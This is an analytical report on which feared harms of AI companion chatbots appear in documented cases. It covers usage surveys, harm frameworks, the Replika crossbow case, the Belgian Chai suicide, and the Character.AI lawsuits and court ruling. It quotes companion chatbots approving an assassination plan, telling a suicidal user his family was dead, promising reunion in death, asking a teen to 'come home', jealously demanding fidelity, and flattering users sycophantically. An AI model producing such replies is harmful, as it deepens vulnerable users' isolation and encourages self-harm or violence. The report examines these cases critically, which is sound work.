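# Which Feared Harms of AI Companions Have Appeared in Documented Cases

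## What people feared from AI companions and what counts as a documented harm

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whatever its maker intended. Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai are built for this purpose, but many people confide instead in a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Writers and film-makers were warning about artificial lovers well before chatbots could keep up a conversation. Since the early 2020s, court files, regulators' decisions, company disclosures, clinical reports and experiments have provided evidence to compare with those warnings.

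Researchers define "AI companion" differently. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whether or not its designer intended it to, so robots and virtual pets count as well as chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to conversational systems designed for sustained social and emotional interaction. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, separates companion products from "companion-like" general chatbots and raises concerns about both. The narrow definition would exclude ChatGPT, and with it a large part of the use and some of the gravest cases.

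Both kinds of product run on a large language model, a program that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then adjust so that people approve of its replies. The model itself keeps no memory of users. Each time the user sends a message, the software assembles a text for the model to continue. That text usually includes the recent conversation and a persona, which is a written description of a character's name, history and way of talking. It often also includes notes or passages saved from earlier conversations. The model then writes the character's next line. A companion can ask on Monday how Friday's job interview went because the software included a saved note about the interview in that text.

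Current systems differ greatly from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed scripted patterns and whose limitations soon became obvious. Nguyen and colleagues observe that current systems adapt to the user's history with them and that their limitations are harder to see.

A bond with a chatbot requires more than continuity. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes relationship-seeking behaviour that includes humour, a distinct personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. A chatbot that appears to confide in users invites them to confide in return, much as people do when getting to know each other. This behaviour often comes with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Kirk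 and colleagues suggest that both may arise because developers train models to win approval in short, isolated exchanges, while people use them for months.

### How many people use them

Published estimates range from 4 percent to 72 percent. Differences in respondents' ages explain part of that range, and differences in what pollsters asked explain most of the rest.

The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Four percent said they used chatbots for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, so the shares among those who do are 8 and 20 percent. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, a chart from the same survey, shows that 20 percent of adults under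 30 use chatbots for emotional support and 7 percent for companionship, compared with 2 percent and 1 percent of people aged 65 and over.

In the poll, 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT and 3 percent used Character.AI, the only companion app listed. Teenagers use both more. In a Pew Research Center (2025) poll of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 that autumn, 59 percent used ChatGPT and 9 percent used Character.AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same poll that 16 percent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

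The high figure, 72 percent, has been widely repeated by journalists and researchers. It comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), an announcement by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children and technology. Its survey described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained that this definition included tools like ChatGPT. Even Common Sense's head of research, Michael Robb, found the figure surprisingly large. Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, reported that Robb wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought the true number was still high. Klein also reported that only about a third of the teenagers who had used a companion did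 so for social interaction. That would be roughly a quarter of all teenagers, which is much closer to Pew's 16 percent than 72 percent is.

Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), shows how much the wording of a question can change the result. It covered 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. About a third of them, or 37 percent of those who used AI, had at some time discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. But when asked whom they would turn to first with such things, 56 percent of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot. The share choosing a chatbot rose to 14 percent among children who often feel lonely.

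Britain looks similar. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults, a sample that matched the UK census, and found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. They report that 68 percent used general-purpose AI for this and 5 percent used AI designed for companionship. These two shares are presumably of the people who had used AI in this way, since 68 percent is more than the 33 percent who had done so.

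Much AI companionship happens on products not sold as companions, but the dedicated apps are still a real market. Claypool cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which counted 337 active, revenue-generating companion products worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025.

### Three fears from fiction

Most public worry about chatbots is fairly practical. Gottfried and colleagues report that when Pew asked adults for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39 percent of respondents thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19 percent thought they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*.

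The dramatic fears about AI companions come from stories, and people still refer to those stories when a new product arrives. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, with its lifelike voice, in May 2024, users immediately compared it to the film *Her*, as Claypool recalls. Three fears recur in popular fiction, and each has to be narrowed somewhat before it can be checked against evidence.

One fear is total control, in which *the companion directs the user's actions and cuts off the user's other ties*. In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot feigns affection for a young programmer so that he will free her, then leaves him locked in. In Drew Hancock's *Companion* (2025), a man instead controls his robot girlfriend, setting her intelligence from a phone app and arranging for her to kill someone, until she gets hold of the phone. Audiences can conclude from either film that someone will exploit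 a person's affection for a machine. Evidence for this fear would be a person who did something serious at a chatbot's urging that they would not otherwise have done, or who dropped friends and family because the chatbot pressed for it. Evidence against it would be users who ignore such urging, or who act on plans they made before they used the chatbot.

The fear of merged minds is vaguer. In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man, Theodore, falls in love with Samantha, an operating system that has read his mail and talks to him through an earpiece all day. She has no body, so their intimacy is all talk and thought. Leigh Whannell's *Upgrade* (2018) makes the merger literal, with an implanted chip that speaks inside a man's head and eventually takes sole control of his body. No chatbot can do that, because it only receives and sends words, sounds or pictures. But it can be true in a weaker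 sense that *user and companion come to share one mind*. Over many conversations, the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies converge, each confirming the other, until the user stops checking them against anything outside. Conversation logs could provide evidence of this, or of users who keep disagreeing with their companions and treating them as something separate. The plot of *Her* supports the sceptics, because Theodore learns that Samantha is talking with 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them.

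The idea of a lover who comes back from the dead as an AI is most closely associated with "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode of *Black Mirror*. A young widow signs up for a service that imitates her dead partner, first in text based on his messages, then with his voice, and finally in a synthetic body. The copy is too unlike him to comfort her, but it resembles him too much for her to destroy it, so she keeps it in the attic. Chatbots that imitate dead people now exist and are called griefbots. The claim to test is that *a simulated dead lover traps the bereaved*. Evidence for this would be people who keep returning against their own wishes, or whose grief fails to ease when that of comparable mourners does. Frequent use alone would not be enough. People who use a griefbot for a while and then stop would be evidence against the claim.

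### What researchers expected

Knox and colleagues read the same fiction, so their November 2025 paper makes a good comparison. Most of them work at the University of Texas at Austin, and they include literature scholars, computer scientists, a psychologist and a lawyer. They looked for dangers in real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, because a risk can appear in fiction long before anyone observes it. They set a low standard for inclusion, listing any trait they found plausibly harmful.

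The authors link a companion's traits to their possible causes and to the harms they may lead to. They list eight common causes, including commercial incentives, short design cycles, training data that contains the trait, and objectives such as maximising engagement. The eleven harms include reduced emotional well-being, reduced autonomy, deception and death. Each link from cause to trait, or from trait to harm, is a testable hypothesis, and the authors say plainly that many are speculative. The scheme separates three questions that news stories tend to run together: whether the product had the trait, whether the trait came from the way the company built or sold it, and whether the trait, rather than something else in the user's life, caused the harm.

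The paper discusses four of its eighteen traits in detail. The *absence of natural endpoints* most clearly shows how causes lead to a trait and then to harms. Software does not age or move away, and a company has reason to keep its subscribers, so the relationship has no natural end. The predicted harms are guilt, lost autonomy, and time and money spent on an obligation the user cannot drop. The paper illustrates this with a post by a Replika user who had begun to wonder what would become of "her" if he could no longer talk to her, and who felt unable to face the next conversation. It also discusses the episode "Be Right Back" in this section. Knox and colleagues take the episode to show that any companion can be hard to leave, whether or not it imitates a dead person.

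*Vulnerability to product sunsetting* means that users may grieve when the company closes the service or changes the model so much that they feel they have lost someone. *High attachment anxiety* means that the companion acts jealous or needy, or shows distress when the user goes offline. In the paper's example, from 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose told an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was happily married. The chatbot replied that he and his spouse did not love each other and that he was in love with the chatbot.

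The last of the four, the *propensity to engender protectiveness*, concerns what people do for a machine that seems to suffer. The paper cites an experiment with a small robot called Nao. When the robot objected fearfully to being switched off, participants left it on more often than when it didn't object, and many said they did so out of compassion. The authors derive from this what they call the empathic shutdown problem, the question of whether people would turn off a companion they love even if they believed it was dangerous.

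This forecast gives AI companions less power than the films do and puts more emphasis on business risks. The fear of control still appears, in the form of possessive and persuasive chatbots, with users seeing less of their friends to avoid upsetting the chatbot. Merged minds have no direct counterpart in the paper. The closest is a short passage on sycophancy, which warns that constant agreement can lead a user into delusional beliefs. The paper gives as much space to the closure of a product as it does to jealousy.

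The paper is only partly a forecast, because its authors drew on events that had already happened. By November 2025, companion apps had been changing and closing for years, and the first deaths had already led to lawsuits. The authors deserve credit for the paper's structure and for any predictions that later came true, but not for listing harms that had already been reported.

### When a bad outcome is a harm

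Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing what happened with two alternatives, one in which the user never had the companion and one in which the user had a more responsibly designed one. The companion has harmed the user, or someone else, if that person is worse off overall than they would have been in at least one of these alternatives.

In an invented case, a man with no friends talks to a chatbot every evening and feels less lonely. When he mentions joining a choir, the chatbot acts hurt, and he stays at home. He may be better off than he would be with no companion, but this definition still counts a harm because he is worse off than he would be with a chatbot that encouraged him to go. A company therefore can't defend a bad design by arguing that it is better than nothing. The definition's weakness is that somebody must say what the better product would have been, and a better version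 of any product can be imagined. To limit this problem, the definition allows comparisons only with realistic alternatives and does not count a mere failure to benefit. The line between losing something and not being given it will not always be clear.

The definition also implies that heavy use is not a harm in itself. Nguyen and colleagues base their study on that point. They define emotional overreliance as dependence on a chatbot for emotional support that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's own judgment, and relational harm as a bad consequence that arises within or through the relationship. In 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, they found at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2 percent and observable relational harm in 10.5 percent, or about a dozen conversations. Reporting the larger figure as the rate of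 harm would overstate it sixfold. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so neither figure is a rate for users at large.

### Four labels for evidence

Calling something a harm of AI companions means claiming that they caused it, so the evidence for each case matters a great deal. This report uses four labels to distinguish the main kinds of evidence.

A harm is *alleged* if someone claims it in a complaint. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for instance, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona before he died by suicide.

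A case is *recorded* if conversation logs or a company's own disclosure show what happened. In the Bing transcript, for example, a chatbot disparages a user's marriage.

*Found* means that a court or regulator has established the claim. Italy's data protection authority decided in 2025 that Luka, the company behind Replika, had broken European data law, in part because it did not adequately check users' ages. A finding covers only the question the authority decided, so this one does not establish that Replika injured any particular child.

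*Measured* means that a study has estimated the harm. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot for a month. Those with relationship-seeking versions reported separation distress, the sadness they felt when conversations ended, about 6 points higher than those with relationship-avoiding versions. Because assignment was random, the difference can be called an effect of the chatbot version. Many measurements come from studies without random assignment. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it rarely or never. According to the report, a single survey cannot show whether AI use leads to loneliness or lonely children seek out AI.

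The four labels are not ranked from weak to strong. Readers can't tell from an average in an experimental trial why one man died, or from a verdict about one man how often such deaths happen. One case can also carry several labels. Very often the messages are recorded but their effect is only alleged. News reports, and the incident databases that collect them, tend to mix the four labels.

Lawsuits need particular care because many end in a settlement, a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claim, usually for money and usually with no admission of fault. No judge or jury weighs the evidence. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and make its internal emails public. A family with a strong case may settle because it cannot face years of litigation. Outsiders can't tell these situations apart, so an allegation that ends in a settlement remains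 an allegation. A ruling that lets a case proceed doesn't prove the allegations either, because at that early stage American courts generally assume that the plaintiff's facts are true and decide only whether they would add up to a legal claim.

The absence of a court finding also doesn't show that a product is harmless. Knox and colleagues describe the obstacles that have defeated similar US suits against makers of video games and social media. Defendants have argued successfully that the user's existing tendencies were to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen a suicide. They have also invoked the constitutional protection of speech. Suits over purely emotional injury are even harder to bring. Someone who becomes isolated and miserable because of a companion, but is physically unhurt, has very little chance of winning a judgment, so the legal record will lean towards deaths and violence.

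Chat logs are the most vivid evidence and the easiest to read too much into. An authentic, complete log proves what the chatbot and the user wrote, and in what order. The order can matter a great deal because it shows who first brought up suicide or a crime. But the definition of harm also requires knowing what would have happened without the conversation, which the log can't show. It leaves out other possible causes, such as the user's illness, a quarrel at home, or nights without sleep. People already in trouble may talk to chatbots more, which would produce terrible transcripts even if the chatbots had no effect. In lawsuits, the public often sees only the passages that one side has chosen. Some transcripts are also fiction, in which a user's words need not reflect their own state of mind. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts from their study because they consisted entirely of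 storytelling. Other evidence can help show whether a chatbot caused harm, such as a diary, testimony from friends, a clinician's notes, or an experimental trial that finds the same mechanism in many people.

### "Overstated" and "missed"

A fear is *overstated* when the evidence supports only a weaker claim than the one in the story. If chatbots encourage plans that users already had, then the fear of control was overstated, though encouragement may still be a serious harm. A fear can also be overstated because nothing like it has been found despite wide exposure, meaning that it could have occurred to many people or in many conversations. A lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against harms that would probably come to light, such as a killing at a chatbot's command, than against harms that would not, such as those to a widow who talks to a simulation every night and tells nobody.

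A harm counts as *missed* if it appears in the record but not in the popular stories, even if researchers or the companies themselves foresaw it. Claypool, for example, quotes Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, on the danger of serving "people on the edge" who might come to the app and then hurt themselves. Less famous fiction also anticipated some harms. Ted Chiang's 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, which Knox and colleagues use to illustrate product sunsetting, follows the owners of digital creatures after the virtual world that housed them shuts down. The researchers' forecast also has gaps, some of them deliberate. Knox and colleagues exclude dangers common to most software, such as privacy risks, except where companionship changes them. A leak of intimate conversations could therefore be missing from the films and barely present in the forecast, even though any data protection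 lawyer would have expected it.

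## The Windsor Castle intruder and the Belgian user of Chai

Two early cases come closest to the fear of total control. In December 2021, after telling a Replika companion about his plan, a young man took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In 2023, a Belgian father of two died by suicide after six weeks of talking to a persona on the app Chai. Headlines about both men used the word "encourage", and some later accounts attribute a larger role to the chatbots.

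A chatbot can contribute to a violent act or a suicide in four ways. It *originates* the plan if the idea first appears in its messages. It *commands* if it tells the user to carry out the plan. It *encourages* if it approves of a plan the user already has, or makes that plan more attractive. It *fails to object* if the user reveals the plan and it just continues the conversation. The fear of total control is about chatbots that originate or command.

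### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

Jaswant Singh Chail pleaded guilty, so no jury heard his case. Psychiatrists disagreed about his state of mind, and the judge listened to six days of their evidence before sentencing him in October 2023. The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) are the fullest public account of what happened.

Chail was 19 and lived in Southampton. He wanted to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops fired on a crowd of Indians, and he mixed this grievance with a fantasy of being a Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*. He sometimes said he had first thought of an attack at school, but one psychiatrist suspected him of editing his journal to make the plan look older than it was. The judge dated the plan to kill the Queen to early 2021. That spring Chail applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family.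 In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" (Sandringham is a royal estate). He looked for a gun on the dark web, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

He joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days after buying the weapon, and named his companion Sarai. The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘encouraged’ man who planned to kill queen, court told* (2023) reports that they exchanged 5,280 messages, many of them sexual. When he asked whether Sarai still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, it answered, "Absolutely I do." On 9 December it suggested a romantic role play. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* quotes Sarai's reply, "That's very wise", and its explanation that he was "very well trained". Vice's *Man Who Tried to Kill Queen With Crossbow Encouraged By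 AI Chatbot* reports that Sarai also said he could succeed "even if she's at Windsor". On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. Sarai reassured him that he could, and he booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day.

Sarai objected when Chail talked about dying. On 11 December he told it that he would probably die after achieving his purpose. It replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. Six days later it described his plan to kill someone as wise. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. It said it would never let that happen, but agreed that the two of them would be united in death. A person who wrote all this would seem badly torn, but a language model playing an affectionate character can produce such contradictory replies.

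Early on Christmas morning Chail climbed into the castle grounds wearing a metal mask. Shortly after ten past eight a protection officer saw him and asked if he could help. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the loaded crossbow when the officer told him to. Nobody was hurt. Two months later he told the police that he had changed his mind while hiding, because he remembered "the woman" telling him that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. The main evidence is Chail's own word, though he gave himself up without a struggle. If he was telling the truth, one of Sarai's messages helped to end an attack that other messages had encouraged.

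The psychiatrists disagreed about his illness. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had treated him at Broadmoor, a secure hospital, thought he had become psychotic, or lost touch with reality. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, saw a lonely, naive and somewhat depressed young man who still knew he was talking to software. Chail had, after all, asked Sarai whether it loved him only because of its programming. They disagreed less about the chatbot's influence. Brown thought Chail's lonely and suicidal state would have left him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement, and Blackwood thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.

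Chail believed that he had seen and heard angels since childhood, and he counted Sarai among them. He told Brown that the angels had encouraged him to assassinate the Queen but had never instructed him to do it, and that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

The judge concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, and perhaps as early as September. Chail believed he was communicating with an angel through the app and would be reunited with it after death. But the judge held that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness and did not result from it. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in Broadmoor, with a further five years on licence. He did not find that Replika's encouragement had caused the crime, and Replika's maker, Luka, was not on trial.

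Under this report's labels, the messages are recorded, and the age of the plan and Chail's psychosis are found. The claim that Sarai strengthened his resolve is expert opinion, which the judge neither adopted nor rejected. Some commentators have gone well beyond that opinion. The Lowy Institute's *How extremists are manipulating AI chatbots* presents the case as an example of radicalisation in which Sarai encouraged Chail. But he had already chosen his victim and bought the weapon when he created Sarai.

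### The Belgian man and Eliza

The evidence for the Belgian case comes from the newspaper La Libre, which spoke to the man's widow, read his private conversations with the chatbot and printed a few extracts. Its article *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) uses the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire for the couple to protect their two young children.

Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. About two years before his death he began to worry about climate change, and the worry grew into an obsession. He withdrew from his family, became very religious and put his hopes for the planet in artificial intelligence. Long before he found the chatbot, Claire had urged him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment.

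Six weeks before he died, he started talking to Eliza, and soon he was talking to it morning and evening. According to La Libre, Eliza adopted his reasoning almost every time and never contradicted him. It also went beyond agreeing with him. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it wrote that they were dead. When he asked whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, it replied, "I feel that you love me more than her." It promised to stay with him forever and told him they would live "together, as one person, in paradise".

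That last message uses the language of merged minds, though a chatbot's promise isn't evidence that Pierre's mind had merged with anything.

Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing his life if Eliza would agree to take care of the planet and save humanity. Some retellings, such as the Inquirer's *Belgian man’s conversations with chatbot lead to suicide*, say the chatbot suggested it. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) attributes the idea to Pierre and reports that Eliza seemed to encourage him. In their final exchange, Eliza asked him why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and then whether he still wanted to join it. He said yes. Eliza does not direct him to any source of help in the printed exchange.

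Claire is convinced that her husband would be alive if he had never met Eliza, and a psychiatrist he had occasionally consulted agreed. Other Belgian journalists were less sure. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, Verheyden (2023) explained that his employer, the Flemish broadcaster VRT, had known of the case for weeks but had never been able to examine the link between the chatbot and Pierre's death objectively. When VRT asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had been psychotic or on medication, the intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational. VRT did not take part in the interview with Claire. Verheyden thought the published extract showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped Pierre.

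Verheyden was right about the missing medical history, and without it nobody outside the family can judge how ill Pierre was. But he read the extract too leniently. The chatbot had promised Pierre paradise in its company, and when it then asked whether he still wanted to join it, it made death more attractive to him.

Mieke De Ketelaere, the AI specialist who had put the family in touch with La Libre, suspected instead that people were toying with Pierre through the chatbot, partly because its replies sounded so human. In the same interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, she also said that the conversation carried on as if nothing had happened after the word suicide came up. Her theory is speculation, and the messages can be explained without it. A model trained on human conversation writes like a human, and a jealous character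 is easy to set up. Chai let its users write their own personas, and its ready-made ones included a "possessive girlfriend", according to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023).

### How Chai responded

The reaction in Belgium was immediate. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reported that Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, called the death "a grave precedent". In a La Libre opinion piece, de Montpellier (2023) treated it as a warning about emotional manipulation and called for preventive controls.

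Chai Research, the company that ran the app, had only a handful of employees. Its co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that the app had 5 million users, and that staff had worked around the clock to add a crisis message as soon as they heard of the death. Thomas Rialan, the other founder, said it would be wrong to blame the open-source model they had built the app on, because Chai itself had worked to make it "more emotional, fun and engaging". Rialan's statement is unusually direct evidence for one of the links that Knox and colleagues propose, from a company's goals to a companion's behaviour.

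After Chai added the new message, Vice's reporter still obtained harmful material about suicide by asking the app for it. Three years later, in March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator reported that Chai had failed to direct users to support services after detecting self-harm in their messages.

Before the crisis message appeared, a De Standaard reporter had tested the app by creating a Chai persona and pretending to be depressed. The chatbot tried to cheer the reporter up a few times, then suggested turning to crime, then killing someone, and then suicide. The reporter had gone along with the talk of crime, but the chatbot brought up suicide itself. This shows that a companion on the app could be the first to suggest suicide, although nothing published shows that Eliza did so with Pierre.

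### Encouragement without control

Neither record shows a chatbot originating the plan or ordering the user to carry it out. The evidence is strong for Chail, because the dates of his searches and purchases don't depend on his memory. It is weaker for Pierre, because only a small part of his six weeks of messages is public. The unpublished messages could include an order to die, though La Libre had read the conversations and would have had strong reason to print one.

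Both records show the chatbots encouraging the users, which goes further than failing to object. Sarai did object to Chail dying, but in the exchanges made public it did not object to his plan to kill the Queen.

It is harder to settle how much the encouragement mattered. Both men were in serious trouble before they opened the apps, so one reading is that illness and intention came first, and the chatbots' replies may have been a symptom of their crises rather than a cause. The same dispute applies to later cases, such as the 2025 killing of Suzanne Adams by her son after ChatGPT had affirmed his delusions about her.

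The other reading is that the companion's agreement removed a check on Chail's plan. A friend who heard such a plan would probably argue with him or call the police. Melley (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*, that Chail had told only Sarai, though his journal says he also told a horse he had met in a field. Valentina Pitardi, a University of Surrey researcher who has studied Replika, told the BBC that the danger is a "vicious mechanism" in which a friend who always agrees keeps reinforcing what the user already thinks.

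The argument that a chatbot can replace a human confidant fits Pierre better than Chail. Chail had hidden his intentions from his family for months before he joined Replika, so Sarai probably did not replace anyone he would otherwise have told. Pierre's wife had already tried to get him help, but in his last weeks he confided in Eliza instead.

The two readings also rest on different comparisons. The evidence is mixed on whether Chail would have been better off with no companion, because Sarai gave him a reason to die but also, by his account, the words that made him stop. The comparison with a better-designed companion is easier. A chatbot that plainly told him not to hurt anyone and never promised to meet him after death would have removed one of his motives, and could still have told him to live. The comparison is also easier for Pierre, whose companion encouraged his suicide. Still, neither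 Chail's crime nor Pierre's death can be confidently attributed to the chatbot.

Another part of the fear of control is that the companion will cut the user off from other people. Chail was already isolated after his twin sister left for university and his grandmother died, and the published messages don't show Sarai urging him to avoid anyone. Researchers have since measured how companion apps press users to stay when they say goodbye, but in the record of this case, Chail kept coming back on his own. Pierre had also begun to withdraw before he met Eliza, but the chatbot told him that his family was dead and that he loved Eliza more than his wife, which is much closer to what the films warned of.

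## Sewell Setzer and the lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14, unlike Chail and Pierre, who were adults. He died by suicide in Florida on 28 February 2024, moments after a persona on Character.AI had asked him to come home to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued, as did the state of Kentucky. The families agreed to settle before any trial, so their cases established much less than readers might expect from such famous lawsuits. But the cases did make public some children's conversations with a companion app, and the court in Garcia's case ruled on whether such an app is a product and whether its messages are speech.

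Character.AI offers characters based on celebrities, fictional figures and ordinary roles such as an interviewer. Users can also create a character by entering a name, a description and a longer definition, and can then share it. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in November 2021. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

### Ten months on the app

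Much of what is public about Sewell's use of the app appears in *Order* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether Garcia's suit could proceed. The order came early in the case, so it summarises Garcia's complaint without testing it. It also reproduces some of Sewell's messages, which count as recorded, though Garcia's side chose the passages.

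Sewell downloaded the app on 14 April 2023. He talked to a teacher character and to one described as a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy), but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. In one exchange he told the Daenerys Targaryen character that he was meaningless in a cruel world, but that he would keep living and trying to get back to her. He asked her not to hurt herself either. The character promised, then asked him to be faithful: "Don't entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women."

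Another character, Rhaenyra, played his aunt and called him "child". In the published excerpt, the character turned an affectionate scene into a romantic one, and the role play then became sexual.

Garcia alleges that Sewell was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit the junior varsity basketball team and did worse in school. He also began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In an undated journal entry, Sewell wrote that he could not go a day without Daenerys, and that when they were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy".

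On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and promised Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". He fatally injured himself moments later. (The order misprints the year as 2025, and Legal Newsline gives 2023, but the date on which his parents took the phone and the date of Garcia's suit leave no doubt that it was 2024.)

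That last exchange doesn't mention death, and a language model continuing a love story would easily produce a line asking the hero to come home. But Sewell had already written to the same character about living, dying and getting back to her, and the complaint also describes remarks that characters made about suicide. Given that history, the reply encouraged him, and it resembles Eliza's question to Pierre about whether he still wanted to join it. The published messages don't show the chatbot raising the idea of suicide first or ordering him to act on it.

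Sewell and Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023 after long conversations with other Character.AI personas, had reportedly both written "I will shift" over and over in their notebooks. "Shifting" is an online practice in which people try to move their minds into another reality, often a fictional one. The chatbot answered Sewell as though Daenerys's world existed, but if he believed he could reach her there, he may have learned part of that idea from other teenagers.

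### The ruling of May 2025

Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which Garcia had also sued, asked Conway to throw out the case. In a decision signed on 20 May 2025 and filed the next day, she dismissed one claim and let the others go ahead.

| Claim | The defendants' main objection | Conway's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The app is a service, not a product | Goes ahead where the claim concerns the app's design |
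| Negligence | They had no special relationship with Sewell, so they owed him no duty | Goes ahead, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Negligence through breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for under-16s | The complaint describes no simulated sexual activity | Goes ahead, because neither side had argued the point in any depth |
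| Failure to warn | Garcia had not shown that she monitored Sewell's technology or usually read warnings | Goes ahead, because no authority requires a plaintiff to show this at the outset |
| Deceptive trade practices | The alleged deception did not harm Sewell | Goes ahead, because characters allegedly insisted they were real people and Sewell allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell received premium features in return | Goes ahead, because those features may not have been adequate payment for his money and data |
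| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous and was not directed at Garcia | Dismissed on both grounds |

Whether Character.AI's app counted as a product mattered because Florida allows people to sue the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness, a rule called strict liability. The standard examples of products are physical objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs. American courts have generally refused to extend the rule to words and ideas, rejecting claims over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons.

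Conway drew on a Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft. A Lyft driver had struck the plaintiff, who claimed that the app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim was about how the app worked, not about any idea it expressed.

Garcia complained about both the content of Character.AI's conversations, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, and the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem or exclude indecent material, and made its characters seem human. Conway allowed the product claims as far as they arose from the design, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

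It's harder to separate design from content in a chatbot than in Lyft's app. According to the complaint, the characters stuttered and typed "Uhm" to seem nervous. The company may have designed this mannerism, but users experience it as words. A trial would also have had to examine whether the alleged defects caused Setzer's death. An age check alone wouldn't have kept a 14-year-old off an app rated for ages 12 and up. It would have helped only if the company had also treated younger users differently, as it began to do in December 2024 with a more restrictive model for under-18s.

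The defendants' main argument, which could have ended the whole case, was that users have a right to receive the characters' messages. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying its beer. But the company still had to show that a language model's output is speech.

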